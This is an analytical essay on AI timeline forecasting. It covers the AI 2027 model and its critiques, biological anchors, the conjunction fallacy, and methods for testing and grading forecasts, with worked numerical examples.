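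In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040. She had decided that an AI able to automate much of AI research would be enough to transform the world, and that training it might take less computation than she had assumed for a more general system. New facts about the brain had little to do with the change. Later progress was faster than her original model allowed for. Sarma and colleagues report that the computation used to train leading systems has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, which amounts to a tenfold increase in under two years. They cite analyses that update models of this kind with newer trends and get central estimates around 2030.

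The part of the model that looked most scientific turned out to matter less than the definition of the goal and the trends in spending and algorithms. Using six anchors showed the uncertainty about how much computation is enough more clearly than a single guess at a year would have, though it didn't remove that uncertainty. It also let Cotra change one assumption and work out the effect on the date.

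### The AI 2027 timelines model

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built the numerical model behind *AI 2027* to forecast the first *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any programming task the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions extends the trend in METR's time horizons. It starts in 2025 with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and calculates when the horizon reaches a threshold. It then adds some months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and shortens the wait to account for AI's growing help with research.

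The model gives a large weight, 45% according to its authors, to a curve that grows faster than an exponential. On this curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, n doublings take

T(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = T(1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T/0.1, or 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, much like the growth equation with φ above 1. Lifland chose a threshold of ten years, and Jurkovic chose a month and a half. The table uses 167 working hours per month and excludes AI's help with research.

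| Threshold | Doublings needed | Time with constant doublings | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 45 months |

Raising the threshold from six weeks to ten years, an 80-fold increase, delays the arrival by more than two years if the doubling time is constant, but by only eight months if it shrinks. The result therefore depends heavily on the 10% figure. With 5%, the ten-year threshold takes 51 months to reach, and with 15% it takes 28.

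titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, made this the main complaint. A computational physicist who writes under that name, the critic found that the original model treated the 10% as certain, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the forecast. The date at which the curve becomes infinite doesn't depend on the starting horizon at all. A Reddit user lowered the start from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

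The data couldn't justify the curve either. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's results, each with three parameters, and both matched the past closely. One predicted an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other predicted a horizon of a few months. This is a clear example of variance. There were 11 data points, and the full model had at least nine parameters, so past horizons could not have determined them all.

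Lifland and Jurkovic set most of the parameters by judgement and didn't try to fit them to the 11 data points. This avoids fitting chance features of so few points, but the forecast then depends on who chooses the values, as with the two thresholds. They gave most parameters a range and ran the model many times with values drawn from those ranges. This represented their own uncertainty well, except where they had fixed a number, as with the 10%.

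### Do longer tasks get easier to add?

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agrees that the original argument for the faster curve was underdeveloped, but says the curve should have been given more weight, not less.

One of their reasons is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. An exponential never reaches infinity, so the trend must speed up at some point if such an AI is ever to exist. titotal finds infinite horizons absurd, because a task that takes a person a thousand years already seems to need something far beyond a good programmer. The authors answer that a horizon compares an AI with people, and that an AI can beat people at every length without being able to do everything.

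They seem to be right about this, but it doesn't settle the forecast. Horizons could double at a steady pace until they reached ten years and only then start doubling faster, which wouldn't change when a superhuman coder arrives. They admit that something like this is conceivable, but think an earlier speed-up is more likely.

Their other reason is that going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialized knowledge, while going from thousand-year tasks to two-thousand-year tasks mostly takes more skill at planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. These skills apply to many long tasks at once, so they expect an AI that acquires them to improve suddenly. titotal expects the opposite for today's systems, because those systems learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for year-long ones.

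The available evidence covers only short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's finding that tenfold increases get harder beyond 30 minutes is evidence against the faster curve. Lifland's intuition is that the curve bends between weeks and months. He estimated how much harder some jumps in task length are than others, without checking what his answers implied for the model. They implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last between hours and weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years. If those estimates are right, a constant 10% is too high for short tasks and too low for long ones.

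The authors had a better answer to the nanosecond test. If doublings get easier as AI improves, a weaker AI should have a longer doubling time as well as a shorter horizon. With each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, an AI ten doublings below 15 minutes would have a horizon of just under a second and a doubling time of 4.5/0.9¹⁰, or nearly 13 months. Anyone who changes the starting horizon therefore has to change the 4.5 months too. This answer defends the curve's consistency but doesn't show that the 10% is right.

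### What the other parts added

Some of the model's errors were hard to notice because it had so many parts. The formula for AI's help with research implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic himself thought that AI had sped it up by 3% to 30%. The authors traced this to a bug, and fixing it moved the median nine months later. The program was only about 300 lines long, as titotal notes. The authors published the code and paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, for finding mistakes. The bug might have gone unnoticed for years in a larger model with unpublished code.

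The authors preferred their more complex version, "benchmarks and gaps". It estimates when AI will reach the top of a test of AI research skills, then extends the time horizon from there to a lower threshold, and finally adds the time needed to cross several more gaps, such as working with large amounts of code. In the write-up, a curve fitted to past test scores predicts when AI will reach the top. But titotal found that the code never used the curve and took each forecaster's own estimate instead. Lifland said the curve had informed those estimates, though they differed considerably from its results.

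Levins advised biologists to trust results that several different models produce. Agreement between the two versions of the AI 2027 model doesn't add much support for their results, because both versions rely on the time-horizon curve and on the same kind of speed-up from AI research.

Correcting everything titotal and Johnson found, and a few smaller points, moved Lifland's median in the simpler version from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. A delay of over two years is large for a forecast that reached only two and a half years ahead, but a 30% chance is still high enough that a government would have reason to prepare.

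The AI Futures Project defends its modeling roughly on the grounds that people have to make decisions that depend on when advanced AI arrives, such as whether to spend three years at law school, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone." *The practical value of flawed models* makes a similar argument, although its author found the faster curve suspicious and set its probability to about zero. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Mowshowitz thinks titotal sometimes goes too far in demanding that every curve match past data.

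A flawed model can help its makers find out what they believe, but it is more dangerous for readers, who may take a precise distribution of dates as evidence when it mostly restates the makers' judgement. Setting the probability of the faster curve to zero is also a judgement, because it means being certain that doublings never get shorter. It would be better to publish the date with and without the disputed part, as in the table above. Lifland did something like this in a June 2025 update, which tested how different assumptions about the curve and about AI's help with research affect the result, and gave the 10% a range. The median in his preferred version moved to 2030.

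The group replaced the model in December 2025. The new one keeps the same kind of curve, but the median reduction per doubling is 8% instead of 10%, and progress is measured in effective computing power instead of months. By then the authors thought the current doubling time was about 5.5 to 6 months. If effective computing power grows at a steady rate, these two small changes move the point where the curve becomes infinite from 4.5/0.1 = 45 months away to about 5.75/0.08 = 72 months away. The authors said the new model's timelines were longer overall than the original's, even though they had become more confident that growth would be faster than exponential.

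### Detail in a model and detail in a story

*AI 2027* is best known for its story, which describes month by month how AI companies and governments might behave until superintelligent machines take over the economy. None of its authors considered 2027 the median year for this to happen. They compare the story to a war game, which can be useful even if the war never happens that way.

Adding an event to a story either lowers the story's probability or leaves it unchanged, because one more thing has to happen. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, and a story adds eight events, each with a 75% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The whole story then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.75⁸, or about 3%.

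Adding detail to a model can move a forecast in either direction. Including AI's help with research made Lifland's median in the more complex version about four years earlier, while fixing a bug in that calculation made the simpler version's median later. A model that includes the doubling time can allow for a range of 2.5 to 9 months, instead of assuming 4.5, and combine the probability of a superhuman coder across that range.

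People often judge a story more likely when it includes more events. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the *conjunction fallacy* in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had been concerned with discrimination as a student, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% of the students they asked chose the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

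Critics have suggested that people read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist", which would make the answer reasonable. That can't easily explain another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, in which nobody saw both options. At a forecasting conference in 1982, they asked one group of professional analysts how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that there would be both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion. The invasion gave the analysts a reason why relations might break down, which made the longer story easier to believe.

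This mistake has a reasonable basis. A story can show a forecaster a route to the outcome that she had overlooked, such as AI systems speeding up AI research, and she may be right to raise her estimate of that outcome after reading it. But she then has to raise it for every version of the future that ends the same way, including those with different companies, dates and quarrels. The outcome is always at least as probable as any one story that leads to it.

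The wording of the question also matters. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of people gave a higher figure for the combination than for heart attacks alone. When they asked how many out of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% did. A reader of *AI 2027* can apply this by imagining 100 futures and writing down how many include a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, then how many of *those* include a foreign government stealing the AI, and so on through the plot.

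## Testing a model before the forecast comes due

Waiting until 2035 to find out whether a model was right will give a clear answer, but too late to use it. Parker describes four ways to judge sooner whether a model is adequate for its purpose. An evaluator can inspect the model's construction, test its parts, test the whole model on a sample of its intended uses, or test it on other cases and allow for how they differ from those uses.

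Inspecting a model requires no data. Parker's example is a climate model that treats the ocean as a slab with no internal movement. Such a model clearly can't show how currents will change as the air warms. Similarly, a model of AI progress that leaves out AI's help with research can't show whether that help will speed research up.

Cotra's biological anchors model shows how testing a model's parts can reveal an error. In a retrospective quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the blogger Scott Alexander found that Cotra had been about right on spending and the price of computation. But she had assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, and the true figure was about 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of AlexNet, an early image-recognition system. Later research found that the apparent speed of progress differs about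 tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy one. A second test case might have exposed the problem in 2020. The model's other errors were smaller and all in the same direction, so they did not offset this one.

An evaluator can test a model of a wind farm directly by comparing its predictions with the farm's output on a random sample of days. Nobody can do this for the automation of AI research, which will happen at most once. Many forecasts describe what would happen under several different policies, but governments will adopt only one, so the predictions for the others can't be checked. When a forecast concerns one of the most dangerous outcomes, nobody wants to wait to see whether it was right. Sarma and colleagues add that older predictions offer little help. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which the experts' predictions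 were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from ones that had already failed.

That leaves indirect tests. For example, engineers who model how radioactive material would spread from a local reactor can check the model against how other materials have spread elsewhere. If those places are flat and the reactor is among hills, a successful test is weaker evidence that the model will work for the reactor.

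The discount can be large for AI. Naam compared task lengths inferred from Epoch's index with companies' records of their own research. At an 80% success rate, the inferred lengths were 33 times those recorded at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. He puts the real figure for OpenAI at about 16 minutes. Some of the gap comes from counting hours differently, but even if that explains a factor of ten, the inferred lengths are still three or four times the recorded ones, or about two doublings. At 131 days per doubling, a forecaster who ignored the remaining gap would be nearly nine months too early.

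### Hiding the later data

In a *hindcast*, a forecaster fits a model to data from before some past date and uses it to predict what came next. Hanson did this by fitting his growth curves to data up to 1900. The curve he preferred fitted the whole record slightly better than the sum of four exponentials, but predicted the twentieth century much worse.

Information from after the forecast date can easily spoil a hindcast. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on claims that language models outpredict the best human forecasters, because researchers tested the models on questions that already had answers, and information about the answers can leak into such tests. Hanson likewise knew how the twentieth century had gone when he decided which curves to try. METR introduced the time horizon only in 2025, so a hindcast of that trend from 2023 uses a measure that didn't exist then. METR has also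 since lowered its estimates for some early systems, and a fair hindcast would start from the figures people had at the time.

A forecast can also help make itself true. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore as saying that his law had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip companies knew they would fall behind if they did not keep pace with it. The law held partly because companies followed it, so its good record is weaker evidence about a period in which they might stop.

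### Comparison with a naive forecast

A small error is unimpressive if a forecast that took no effort would have had a smaller one. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the median forecasts for the end of 2025 from a survey of 421 people, along with the latest values when the survey began or soon after. The last two columns compare the medians' errors with the errors from predicting no change.

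| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Forecasters' error | "No change" error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 | 47 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 48.1 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 16.7 |
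| Annualized revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 14.4 | 25.7 |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The forecasters beat a "no change" forecast, which repeats the old figure, on all five benchmarks, though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified. They did nearly eight times worse than "no change" on public concern. "No change" is easy to beat when everyone expects a figure to rise, so a better naive forecast for benchmarks and revenue would repeat the previous year's growth.

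The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. The survey's starting figure relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, and Epoch AI's estimate for the end of that year is $6.4 billion, 1.36 times as high. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the survey's figure, but revenue grew about 4.75-fold from Epoch AI's, 1.4 times as much. The outdated starting figure therefore caused about half of the error, and underestimating growth caused the other half.

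### Changing one assumption at a time

A forecaster can find out which inputs most need checking by changing each one in turn and recording how much the answer changes. Suppose the largest AI project can buy one ten-thousandth of the computation it needs, and the amount it can buy doubles every year. If algorithms improve by 30% a year, the gap shrinks by a factor of 2 × 1.3 = 2.6 each year and closes in 9.6 years. If they improve by 200% a year, it shrinks by a factor of 6 each year and closes in 5.1 years. Raising this input nearly halves the wait, so it would deserve more of a forecaster's time than most of the others.

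Varying one assumption at a time misses effects that appear only when two change together. In the AI 2027 model, a higher threshold delays the date far more if the doubling time is constant than if it shrinks. Someone who tested the threshold only with a shrinking doubling time would conclude that it hardly matters, so the most influential assumptions are worth varying in pairs too. Neither test can show the effect of something the model leaves out.

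### Agreement among different models

Levins proposed a test for that problem in his 1966 article. If several models simplify in different ways and still give the same result, the result probably doesn't come from any one simplification. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." In his example, three different models all implied that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broad range of conditions.

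Orzack and Sober replied in 1993 that agreement among models proves something only if one of the models is known to be true. If all of them are false, they may give the same result because they share an error. Levins answered that the models share a core, C, and differ in their other assumptions, V₁, V₂ and so on. If C gives the result R when combined with each reasonable alternative for V, then R depends on C alone, and biologists can look for evidence about C in nature.

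This is a good reply, but it gives up part of the original claim. Agreement between models shows which simplifications don't matter, but only observation can show whether the core they share is true. For example, both curves in the AI 2027 model reach a six-week horizon within four years, which suggests that the shape of the curve isn't decisive for that forecast. But both use a horizon measured on METR's tasks, and if real work is harder than those tasks, both dates are too early.

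Shared errors also limit what a forecaster gains by averaging. Suppose five models each have a typical error of five years, which combines a four-year error they all share with an independent three-year error (4² + 3² = 5²). Their average has a typical error of √(4² + 3²/5) ≈ 4.2 years, and adding more such models cannot bring it below four. The forecasts may still agree closely enough to look reassuring. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which makes shared errors likely.

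### What the early results show

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasts of four benchmark scores. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to rise from about 7% to 13% by June 2022, but it reached about 50%. They also expected 57% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the best score was about 68%. The starting scores were right, so bad inputs can't explain the miss on MATH. The forecasters had extrapolated from slow progress, and then Google trained a model on mathematical text and had it reason step by step.

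AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found an error in the other direction. Progress on the quantities that Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo could measure was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise by 13 points by mid-2025, and it rose by 2.5. But OpenAI's annualized revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly higher than the $18 billion they had predicted.

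The AI Futures Project traced two of the misses to causes other than the model's structure. Time horizons had grown at 0.66 times the pace shown on a graph it published with the scenario, but the graph contained a mistake. Compared with a correct run of the same model, they had grown at 1.04 times the predicted pace. AI's help with research was also well behind the forecast. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that its starting estimate had been too high because METR had not yet published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI. Nobody could have corrected that input error in April 2025.

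The AI Futures Project got 65% by averaging the 15 predictions by category, because seven of them concern computing power. Taken individually, the predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project raised its estimate to about 75% in July 2026. The scenario's takeoff runs through 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The project expected slower growth in chips and staff, so it pushed the range later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

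Most other forecasters underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP, which collects predictions from AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records on other questions) and the public. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares some of these predictions with results. Most of the panel expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but AI reached it in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but it was $100 billion by July.

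Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organization 80,000 Hours, was more optimistic than most of the panel but still too cautious. He predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the best score was already 40% a year earlier and reached 94% in September. He gives two explanations. First, he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, which gave his model a bad input. Second, he assumed that scores rise by equal amounts, when early on they tend to rise by equal factors. If a score has doubled from 2% to 4%, a Similar step starting from 10% is more likely to take it to 20% than to 12%. This second mistake was in the model itself, so better data on past scores would not have fixed it.

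Todd was grading his own forecasts, and the misses on mathematics, programming and time horizons are closer to one mistake than to three, because anyone who expected the post-2024 acceleration to fade would have guessed too low on all of them. He also reports that most forecasters rightly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

Success on these questions is weak evidence of accuracy on longer forecasts. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later. The year's results were therefore no reason to prefer either group's view of the 2030s.

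Some forecasts cannot be graded because they don't define what they predict. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* graded its ten predictions from the previous year in October 2026 and found two right, five partly right and three wrong. The report counts a prediction as right only if every condition comes true, but its new list ends with "AGI 2027", which it does not define. LEAP's question, by contrast, is when AI will outperform the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times the cost of a human.

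### How little testing the models have had

Sarma and colleagues found that single teams or individuals build most of the influential models, and that outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. Weather and economic forecasters have competing research groups that do this routinely. titotal and Johnson did some of this work for AI 2027, with large effects on the forecast. Models that nobody has examined so closely probably contain mistakes too.

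The review rates trends in computing power and investment as highly robust signals, and predictions of specific years as weak ones. These ratings describe how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurate they are. It would be reasonable to rely on those trends when planning for the next couple of years, and to put much less weight on a model's median date.

### When to drop a model

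If a forecaster can blame every failed prediction on a wrong input, they will never have to give up the model. One fair rule is to correct the input once, then test the corrected model on data not used in the correction. If it fails again in the same direction, the model's structure is probably wrong.

A model dropped for one purpose can still be used for others. Parker's *When is a model inadequate for a purpose* (2022) describes how climate scientists responded when several sophisticated new models implied much more warming than earlier research had. They gave some of these models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but kept them for some other variables. Parker also suggests using an inadequate model for a less demanding purpose. A model that fails to predict when AI will automate research might still show that a certain route to automation is possible.

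Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what evidence would force a reassessment. They suggest revising the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI completes software projects of several weeks by itself or automates more than half of AI research. The first condition is fairly easy to check, but the second needs a definition of "half", because the dates when AI automates half of the tasks, half of the hours and half of the value could be years apart.

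### A record for one forecast

OpenAI reported that its agents' success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. A forecaster could use these figures to write the following record in November.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | What success rate will OpenAI report on these tasks for May 2027? |
| Model | The odds of success keep growing at the same rate |
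| Forecast | 66% |
| Naive forecasts | 35% (no change), 57% (another 22 points) |
| Omitted factors | Harder tasks, pauses in training, limits on computing power, faster progress caused by AI's own research |
| Expected error | About 15 points either way |
| Drop the model if | The rate is below 45% or above 85% |
| No test if | OpenAI stops publishing the figure or changes how it counts success |

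The odds rose from 0.13/0.87 = 0.15 to 0.35/0.65 = 0.54, a factor of 3.6 in seven months. Another such rise gives odds of 1.94, or 66%. Varying the growth rate from half to one and a half times that speed would give a range of 51% to 79%, which serves as a rough estimate of the expected error. Once the forecaster has the monthly figures, she can replace this range with a hindcast that fits the model to March through July and predicts October.

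A result below 45% would mean that the odds had grown at no more than about a third of the earlier rate. A result above 85% would mean they had grown at nearly twice the earlier rate or more. The model would be just as wrong in that case, though people are less likely to abandon a model because its forecast was too low.

The forecaster also has to decide now how to account for harder tasks. Otherwise, she could blame them for any low result. She might ask OpenAI to rerun a fixed sample of October's tasks in May. If the new agents succeed at 66% of the old tasks but only 40% of the current ones, the model has described the agents' ability well but failed to predict the reported rate. She should then stop using it to predict that rate.
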